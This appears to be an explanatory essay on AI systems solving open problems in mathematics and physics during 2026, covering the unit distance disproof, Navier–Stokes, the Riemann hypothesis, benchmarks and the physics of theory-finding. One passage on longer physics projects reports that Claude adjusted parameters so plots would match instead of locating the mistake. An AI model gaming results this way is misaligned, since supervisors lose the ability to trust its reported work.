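Real research provides better evidence about leading models. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a row gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős found that a grid can do much better if we shrink it. Any point well inside the grid has 12 others five steps away in a straight line. Four are directly up, down, left or right. The other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, which is a distance of five because 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid so that five steps become one unit, there are about 6n pairs. Other distances give more, and Erdős's best grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a fixed number. The extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that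 no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model wrote the proof in one attempt, without human help. The proof shows that the number of pairs of points one unit apart among n points can grow at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be about 0.014. This is a small gain in practice, since getting ten times as many unit distances per point would take about 10⁷¹ times as many points. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) notes that the best upper bound is still n^(4/3), so the exact answer remains unknown.

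The model's idea starts from Erdős's grid. Each grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many richer number systems of this kind, called number fields. If we also allow √2, for example, each number needs four whole-number coordinates instead of two: a + bi + c√2 + di√2. The number of coordinates is the degree of the field. Every such number is still a point in the plane.

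The model kept the size of the numbers within a fixed limit and let the degree of the field grow. Sawin explains why people who thought of using richer fields would probably have given up. The natural approach is to choose one field and take more and more points from it, but that gives the same growth as Erdős's grid whichever field we choose, so there seems to be no reason to try others.

To see why this works, suppose, with made-up figures, that each increase in the degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit distances from each point by 1.1. After f increases there are 1,000^f points, with about 1.1^f unit distances each. Since 1.1 is about 1,000^0.014, n points have about n^1.014 unit distances, however large n gets. The difficult part is finding an endless sequence of fields in which the factor for unit distances stays above 1. The model got these fields from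 a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964.

### What mathematicians thought was new

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof and traced its main ingredients to earlier work. Number theorists already knew the sequences of fields, and others had used them to pack spheres and design codes. A paper on a different question had used a similar method to produce many suitable numbers. The new steps were letting the degree grow in this problem and seeing that the ingredients could then be combined.

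The dependence on older work is also visible when the proof is formalized in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line formal version that assumes two results from the theory of Golod and Shafarevich without proving them.

The nine mathematicians disagree somewhat about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar calls it extremely ingenious and thinks it shows current models can have original ideas. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, considers it a natural but far from trivial extension of Erdős's grid. He thinks people missed it because someone would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the right theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the paper could have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but that nobody had a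 reason to assemble them.

Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields and thought of letting the degree grow, but this is hard to keep track of and often leads nowhere. He suggests that models may have an advantage because they can explore such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. This supports the biological view more than the inheritance view, because Tsimerman had the necessary concepts and the effort held him back.

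The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers proposes measuring how much originality a proof requires by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the expert needs k yes-or-no hints and t steps of further work, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without the hints could try all 2^k combinations. Ten hints give about a thousand combinations, and 40 give about a trillion.

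For the unit distance problem, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalize the known grid. Gowers guesses that the full series of hints would be fairly short. He contrasts this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof, which settled almost all of a related Erdős problem and needed several surprising ideas. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. He had less reason for relief two months later, when another OpenAI model proved a famous conjecture about graphs, although AI settled three other well-known conjectures that July by disproving them.

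### Proofs, techniques and theories

Whether models can form new mathematical concepts depends on how much novelty we require. A new proof settles a question someone has already stated, and it may use only known methods. A new technique is a way of reasoning that also works on other problems. A new theory introduces definitions that change which questions people ask.

| | Human example | From AI by late 2026 |
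|---|---|---|
| New proof | Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which also brought new techniques | Many |
| New technique | The tools of Guth and Katz, which solved many further problems | Probably some, but their reach is still unclear |
| New theory | Group theory | No clear case |

The unit distance result is a new proof. Whether it is also a new technique depends on what else it can prove. Sawin found serious obstacles to applying it to two closely related questions, about the number of different distances between points in a plane and about unit distances in three dimensions. Bloom still expects number theorists to look for other uses in geometry, but he notes that the construction brings no powerful new geometric tools. OpenAI's method for matrix multiplication may be a stronger candidate for a new technique, since it achieved far more than decades of improvements to the earlier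 methods.

There is much less evidence that models have formed new theories. In August 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company's latest model "isn't building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting conjectures, as quoted by Alberto of The Algorithmic Bridge. Litt made a similar judgment in September. Both spoke before the large autumn releases, but those mainly answered questions that people had chosen.

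The gap could exist partly because theories are hard to check. A model that makes bold guesses will often be wrong, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) derives a limit on a model's expected number of discoveries relative to its false claims. Lean can reject false theorems but not useless definitions. People have the same trouble judging definitions, so this explanation fits the shared-limits view as well as the inheritance view.

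Models may also have built few theories because developers have mostly asked them to solve problems from lists. Litt points out that many mathematicians in his field work on long research programs instead. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, though he calls this a guess.

Even if a model has already invented an important concept, we might not know yet. Évariste Galois, who did much to create group theory, died in 1832. His main work on it was not published until 1846, and Camille Jordan's influential book on the subject appeared only in 1870.

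## What AI's record on open mathematical problems shows

Proofs are easier to count than theories because people have usually stated the question in advance, and the answer is either right or wrong. Solved problems are therefore good evidence on whether AI systems face the same limits as people, provided we also consider how much people helped and how many attempts failed.

### From olympiad problems to research

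In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People wrote the problems and graded the proofs, but nobody helped the models during the contest.

Thomas Bloom's website lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the more obscure ones and leave a core of hard problems that mark the limits of our knowledge, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the site's 1,179 problems, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He and a colleague, Mark Sellke, soon used GPT-5 to find solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. But those solutions had already been published, so the model had only done a good literature search.

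Over the next few months, models helped find new solutions to some minor problems. People chose the problems, wrote the prompts and checked the results. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that mathematicians had forgotten many of these problems until the website revived them, and that the solutions used well-known techniques with simple changes.

Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a test based on problems from their own research. They had a short, unpublished proof for each problem, so a model could not copy the answer. In the first round, OpenAI solved five of the ten problems with limited human supervision, according to AI-Radar's *L'AI supera gli umani nei test di matematica a livello di dottorato*. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves so that the companies could not help. Thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs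 without knowing which system had written them. At least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems.

In mid-2026, AI began to settle famous problems. In May, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture without human help. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomials has an inverse. He said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

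On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of its model Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into papers, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can form a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Friction within the fluid tends to prevent this. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof, checked in Lean, that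 a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest when a smooth force acts on it.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof together and finished it 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take 37 people 60 years to read at eight hours a day. The computing cost several million dollars.

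By OpenAI's account, its staff guided the search while the agents worked out the mathematics. The staff told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a disproof. When about 100 agents found a singularity in a fluid without friction, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

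The agents also had human mathematics to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the strategy. They produced a singularity by combining infinitely many layers, each a smooth solution on its own. The missing step was to keep the combined force smooth, which the prize problem requires.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's models. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumors about their progress. According to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but cannot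 rule out that anonymized data from those sessions helped improve its models. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result about Navier–Stokes.

### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of roughly 4,000 that it had given its model. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved and claims special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 others within a day. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research at this level.

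OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to tell what people contributed besides the problems. Some results also build on others in the release. For example, one paper is about whether any algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new papers from the same day.

Another paper came close to the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

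ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers a + bi. The extended function equals zero at infinitely many points where a is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that a is 1/2 at all of them. OpenAI's model proved that a is never above 7/8 at these points, which by symmetry means it is never below 1/8.

These zeros determine how accurately we can estimate the number of primes below a given value. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. Ignoring some smaller factors, the October result limits the error of the standard estimate to about (10¹⁶)^(7/8), or 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about (10¹⁶)^(1/2), or 100 million. Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the hypothesis itself.

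### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He had been interested in the problem since he was a student. According to his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier setting and then steered the search toward one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So an expert appears to have given more mathematical direction here than OpenAI's staff did for Navier–Stokes.

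Lean has confirmed the proof, but nobody can yet explain it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The 17 million lines of Lean code do not necessarily mean that the argument is long, because Lean requires a full proof of every result that a paper can simply cite. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page paper whose result took 1.2 million lines to formalize. At that ratio, 17 million lines would correspond to about 255 pages.

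A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still checking it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). If the draft is correct, people were able to prove the hypothesis themselves, though it took them more than 160 years.

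### How the pace compares with earlier years

To find out how unusual these months were, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The rate rose from less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year, an increase of roughly 70 times or more.

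This ranking is useful because it does not depend on which results the companies chose to advertise. However, the number of mentions measures how famous a problem is, not how hard or important it is. AI companies also like to attack famous problems, so progress may be faster on the top 100 than in mathematics generally. The change on Bloom's list has been less dramatic. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, tracks the share of Erdős problems that the site's database counts as resolved, which has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first snapshot. Some of that rise may come from old solutions that people have only now noticed.

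djbinder's data also help to test a common explanation of AI's success. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, which appeared on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website in August 2026, argues that AI results are mostly counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. This was a reasonable description of the early summer, when the unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release is similar, with 78 counterexamples among 372 problems, or 21%.

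These counts don't settle whether AI mostly reuses known techniques, but there is more evidence for that part of the claim. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* concluded that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that he had found one of his own techniques in two of the October solutions. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer was stunned because the two problems were so far apart, and he called the solutions deeply creative. He also pointed out that mathematicians are known for applying the same few tricks again and again.

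### How many attempts failed

The selection problem makes it hard to judge a model from its published successes. If one company solves ten of the 12 problems it tries and another solves ten of 1,000, both can publish ten impressive papers, and readers can't tell the companies apart. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out how much computing they used, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

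Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI said each of the ten August solutions cost less than $2,000, but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Understanding AI guesses that the model solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. At 5%, ten solutions would require 200 attempts. If each failure cost as much as a success, each solution would have cost about $40,000 including failures, or $200,000 at a 1% success rate.

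Epoch AI avoids the selection problem by choosing the problems in advance. FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 unsolved problems, each of which asks for something that a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, for a problem that Epoch had rated "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch then ran several models in its own setup and found that three could solve the problem at least some of the time. By early August, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. A perfect score may be impossible, because Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the kind it asks for.

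Epoch's second test, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 problems that Bloom chose from 652 open ones because they seemed especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on its own, with one attempt and a $300 budget per problem. When Epoch introduced the test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

The table compares the known success rates.

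| Problems | Tried | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements already written in Lean | 353 | 9 | A formal proof-search agent; some were only parts or variants of problems |
| First Proof, round two | 10 | 7 | Short human proofs existed; at least one of four systems passed |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, to early August | 50 | 3 | Many people and models could try |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September | 68 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem |
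| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 | Unreleased model; includes partial solutions |

The rates are not directly comparable. FrontierMath Erdős probably understates what models can do, because a model may find the right argument but exhaust its budget before writing the proof in Lean. OpenAI's October model was also stronger and worked on a different list of problems. Still, most attempts on hard open problems fail. Failure matters less for a machine than for a person, because a company can afford thousands of attempts, while a mathematician may lose a year to one failed attempt. We also do not know the human success rate, because mathematicians rarely publish their failures either.

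Even without the selection problem, it is hard to measure how much AI has sped up mathematics. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried in August 2026 in *How much has discovery accelerated?*. It looked at several famous lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026, one of them only in part, which it considered weak evidence of an acceleration. The Erdős list contains far more problems but often lacks reliable solution dates. Paper counts are also a poor measure because they don't account for quality. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July.

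METR also found no acceleration in the search for a lower matrix multiplication exponent, but OpenAI beat the record exponent by a wide margin two months later. The proofs about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis also came after METR's note. Its counts are therefore out of date, though its caution about measurement still applies. AI use has also spread among ordinary mathematicians. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

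### What AI has not solved

Four of the seven Millennium problems were still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report. They are P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics of particle physics. OpenAI has published partial results on Hodge and on Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. Its agents also tried all the open Millennium problems in September, but staff moved the agents to Navier–Stokes within days. AI systems have therefore been trying to solve these problems for months at most, so their failure so far is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

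The search for high-rank elliptic curves is difficult in a different way. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3 and y = 5, since 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, which gives another solution in fractions. Every solution in fractions comes from the first one by steps like this, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 needs 32 independent starting solutions.

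Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record didn't reach 29 until 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). These searches made much faster progress than earlier ones, but they used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit. Computers can easily check a proposed curve, but that has not been enough to produce a fundamentally better method for this problem.

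Mathematicians also see choosing questions as harder to automate than answering them. Anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but Tao (2026) points out that almost none of them lead to new insights or connections. AI is using up the fruitful problems, and it is not clear that anyone can replace them as fast as AI solves them.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics instead of asking what will happen. He is concerned with who should choose the field's direction, not what machines can do. Even if a model could pick excellent questions, mathematicians might still prefer to pick their own.

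Everyday research also includes work that models do less well. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes one person's mathematical work about 50% more productive, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The rest of the work includes thinking of theorems, rewriting arguments for clarity, and understanding the results. If AI did its share instantly, a 50% gain would mean that this share had been about a third of the work, so faster proofs alone cannot raise the figure much further.

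### What the record means for the four views

The strongest support for the biological view comes from proofs. If the view is right, machines should not get stuck where people do, and in 2026 AI settled many problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The Navier–Stokes proof also took more work than any group of people could do in four days. But experts guided some of the most important results, so the record does not yet show that machines could have done as well alone.

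The shared-limits view is now hard to defend if it means people had already proved nearly everything within reach. But problems that are hard for people still tend to be hard for machines. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical October result. Machines seem to face much of the same increase in difficulty but can go further before they have to stop. The view also remains plausible when applied to choosing questions, where neither people nor machines get quick feedback.

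METR's data give some support to the different-limits view, because AI did not speed up every field that has good automatic checks. Through August 2026, the chess program Stockfish and the optimization software Gurobi were improving no faster than before, even though changes to them are easy to test. The researchers suggest that companies may have spent less on these tasks or may be keeping their progress secret, or that the tasks may suit language models less well. The Riemann proof points to another possible limit specific to machines. A model that can keep track of an enormous argument may have little need to find a shorter one. Masullo's draft is 900 pages long, while the attempt to write out Claude's argument passed 250,000 pages.

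How that proof bears on the inheritance view depends largely on the mathematics it uses. The Navier–Stokes result and many of the October results used known techniques, which fits the view well. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. A new connection would be impressive but would still fit the inheritance view, while a new type of mathematics would be strong evidence against it. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell which of the two it contains.

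## How far the findings carry over to physics

The problems AI solved in 2026 came mostly from mathematics, where Lean can check a finished proof. The Navier–Stokes equations come from physics, but OpenAI's result about them is a theorem, so nobody had to measure a real fluid to check it. Of the three kinds of work physicists do, only derivation is much like proving theorems.

| Kind of work | Example | What can serve as a verifier |
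|---|---|---|
| Deriving the consequences of a known theory | Using Newton's law of gravitation to calculate where Mars will be next year | Algebra software, numerical tests and agreement with known results |
| Proposing a new theory | Replacing Newton's law with Einstein's general relativity | Existing measurements and theories that already work, though several new theories may agree with them |
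| Finding out by experiment which theory is true | Measuring how much the sun bends starlight | New measurements |

### Deriving the consequences of a theory

A derivation in physics is usually less strict than a mathematical proof. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that physicists mostly calculate approximate answers and often leave the size of the error unstated. For example, the formula for the period of a pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side starts with the value for tiny swings, then adds a first correction of 0.76% and a second of 0.005%. A physicist would normally stop after the first and treat the second as a rough estimate of the remaining error.

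This method can fail even when all the algebra is correct, so a program that checked every line of the calculation would not detect the failure. In some quantum theories, an effect has a size of about e^(−1/g), where g is the strength of a force. If we try to write this as a sum of powers of g, every term is zero, so calculating more corrections never reveals the effect. But at g = 0.5 its size is about 0.14, which is too large to ignore.

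Test designers avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a definite final answer. One such test, TPBench, has 57 problems at five levels, from easy undergraduate exercises to research. Each of the 11 research problems is about as hard as one difficult step in a published paper. The model writes its answer as a short Python function, and the grader runs the function on test values, so formulas that look different count as the same if they give the same numbers. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could solve almost none of the problems above undergraduate level. By January 2025, the o3-mini models could solve about half of the advanced graduate problems and a few of the research ones.

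A harder test, CritPt, covers most of modern physics. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges based on their own research and divided them into 190 smaller steps. They consider a challenge about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. The answers, such as decimals with several digits, are hard to guess. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* that the best model, GPT-5, solved 5.7% of the challenges, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the original test, 35.7%, according to *CritPt Benchmark*, a results page run by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis.

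Models' scores are much lower in physics than in mathematics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, suspected that the tests were at fault, and asked physicists, most of them at Yale, to check six of them. One question was about the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that of 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 were genuine physics errors.

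The difference was especially large on CritPt. The physicists checked 56 of its challenges and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got 82.6% right before they corrected any questions. Artificial Analysis had given the same model 32.3% on 70 challenges. Most of the gap must come from how the two groups ran and graded the test, because the model would have scored 66% on the full 70 even if it had failed all 14 that the physicists left out. After the physicists repaired some questions and dropped two, the score rose to 87.5%.

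These higher scores are also open to doubt. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the physicists had to work out their own, and some of those may be wrong. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after flawed questions were dropped, leaving 116 of the 202. But the physicists had looked for flaws only in questions that the model had failed, so dropping the flawed ones was almost certain to raise its score. CritPt's creators have since revised their test, and Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses 40 hard questions from the new version in its overall ranking of models.

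Models did even better on a newer test of quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (October 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues gave 75 problems to 39 models. Twelve models got more than 95% right, and GPT-6.1-Sol got all 75 right, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. An algebra program could confirm only 68% of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers by itself. Another model, Claude Opus 5, compared the rest with the reference solutions and accepted them. So automatic checking in physics may depend on a model's judgment even when the answer is an exact formula.

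Liu and colleagues also found right answers that the model's written reasoning did not support. In some of the remaining mistakes, models gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. *SciGame* found a similar pattern when it altered well-known laws.

Models have also helped derive new results. In February 2026, the physicists Alfredo Guevara and Andrew Strominger and three colleagues, two of them at OpenAI, released a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It gives the chance that gluons scatter in a special case where physicists had generally assumed it was zero. The team worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand and got very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours. The physicists checked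 that the formula satisfied a standard rule for building large cases from smaller ones, and that it behaved correctly when the energy of one gluon approached zero.

Liu and colleagues mention another example from Anthropic, a "nine-loop" calculation in a simpler theory related to the theory of gluons. Each loop adds a round of corrections, and the amount of work grows very quickly with the number of loops.

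Longer projects need closer supervision. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude through an entire research calculation in particle physics in about two weeks, instead of the year he would normally expect. But he caught Claude adjusting parameters to make plots match rather than looking for the mistake. A less experienced supervisor might have missed this, and no program like Lean was available to reject the work.

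The biological view fits best for derivation, because long calculations strain human memory and patience, and models can now do many of them far faster than people. Weaker checks also limit models, since physics offers fewer rewards that a program can verify than mathematics does, but physicists face the same shortage when they check one another's work.

### Proposing a new theory

A new theory has to agree with existing measurements, but it can predict them well and still miss the cause. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. His laws predict a planet's position accurately, but they do not include a force, so they cannot be used to calculate how an apple falls. In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law that covers both kinds of motion.

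Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They proceeded as follows:

1. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions at regular intervals.
2. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave every interval its own token, so that an orbit became a sequence of tokens, much like a text.
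3. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.
4. They trained it further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points and had the model fill in the rest.
5. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that matched the model's forces.

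If the model had been using Newton's law, the program should have found that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Instead, it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance. A simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law from the same examples, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

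The model also produced a wrong law when Vafa and colleagues gave the two bodies similar masses. With a much heavier star, the test may seem unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. They also tried three language models from 2025, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. Each model received the positions in an orbit and 10 of the 450 forces, without being told that these numbers were forces, and most of its estimates for the rest were poor.

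To see what the orbit model could have learned instead, we can predict a planet's next position in Newton's way:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose that, in convenient units, a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1, where gravity accelerates it toward the sun at a rate of 1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Since the sun is at (0, 0), gravity changes only the first coordinate, by 0.2² × (−1) = −0.04. The next position is (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0 + 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. This method needs only two positions and the force, whereas Kepler's method fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continues along it.

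At Stanford, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the inductive biases that lead a transformer to Newton's method. They made three changes to the way the model learned:

- They gave it coordinates as ordinary numbers. With 7,000 separate tokens, a network starts with no information about which intervals are next to each other, and the original model had learned this only roughly.
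- They added small random errors to the earlier positions during training. Otherwise, the model's own errors built up until its planets fell into the sun or flew away.
- They limited how many earlier positions it could use.

The first two changes made the predictions more accurate, but the model represented the force precisely only when the researchers limited it to two positions. They measured how well they could calculate the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the numbers inside the network. In the table, 1 would be a perfect match.

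| Positions available to the model | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with 100 positions also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out errors. A developer who chose between the two models by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses. Predictive accuracy does not show whether a model has learned the underlying law.

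The result also gives some support to Aenugu's idea that a small memory can lead to better concepts. A model that can use only two positions has no long curve to fit, so it has to calculate something like a force. But Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's method needs two positions and that they should look for the force inside the network. A physicist looking for an unknown law has neither advantage. They also used the same sun in every simulation, so their model could not have learned how gravity depends on the sun's mass. The model also never produced an equation.

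These small networks provide little evidence about the limits of what machines could achieve, because a current language model can write equations and test them with a program. They are better evidence that a model can predict well without learning a theory. To get a theory, developers would have to reward simple laws that also work in new situations. For example, they could train a model on the motion of planets and test its law on falling apples.

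Even this would not cover everything that theorists do. Sous, who worked on the Yale audit, argues in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation matters. One of his examples is the work of Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher on phase transitions, such as the point where a heated magnet loses its magnetism. The problem was too hard in three dimensions but easy in four, so Wilson and Fisher solved it in 4 − ε dimensions for very small ε, then set ε to 1 to return to three. Nothing guaranteed that this would work, since 1 is not very small. But even the simplest version of their method gives 0.58 for one important quantity whose accurate value is 0.63, while the older approximation gave 0.5.

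According to Sous, AI agents still drift during research projects, forget what they have already established and often struggle to find a useful next step. Nobody has shown that a model can propose a major new physical theory, and the models trained only on historical text are too weak to rediscover a known one.

For new theories, the different-limits view fits the orbit experiments best, because what the model learned depended on the form of the data and the available memory. The inheritance view may also be right about leading models, because they take their idealizations from physics textbooks. As in mathematics, people also find it hard to judge whether a new idea will be fruitful.

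### Finding out which theory is true

When two theories agree with all the existing data, someone has to make a new measurement to decide between them. If we treat light as fast particles, Newton's theory predicts that the sun bends starlight passing near its edge by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity predicts 1.75. Astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse in 1919 to measure the bending, because the sun is otherwise too bright. Other predictions took much longer to test. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists did not detect any until 2015, when they had instruments that could measure a change in length much smaller than the width of a proton.

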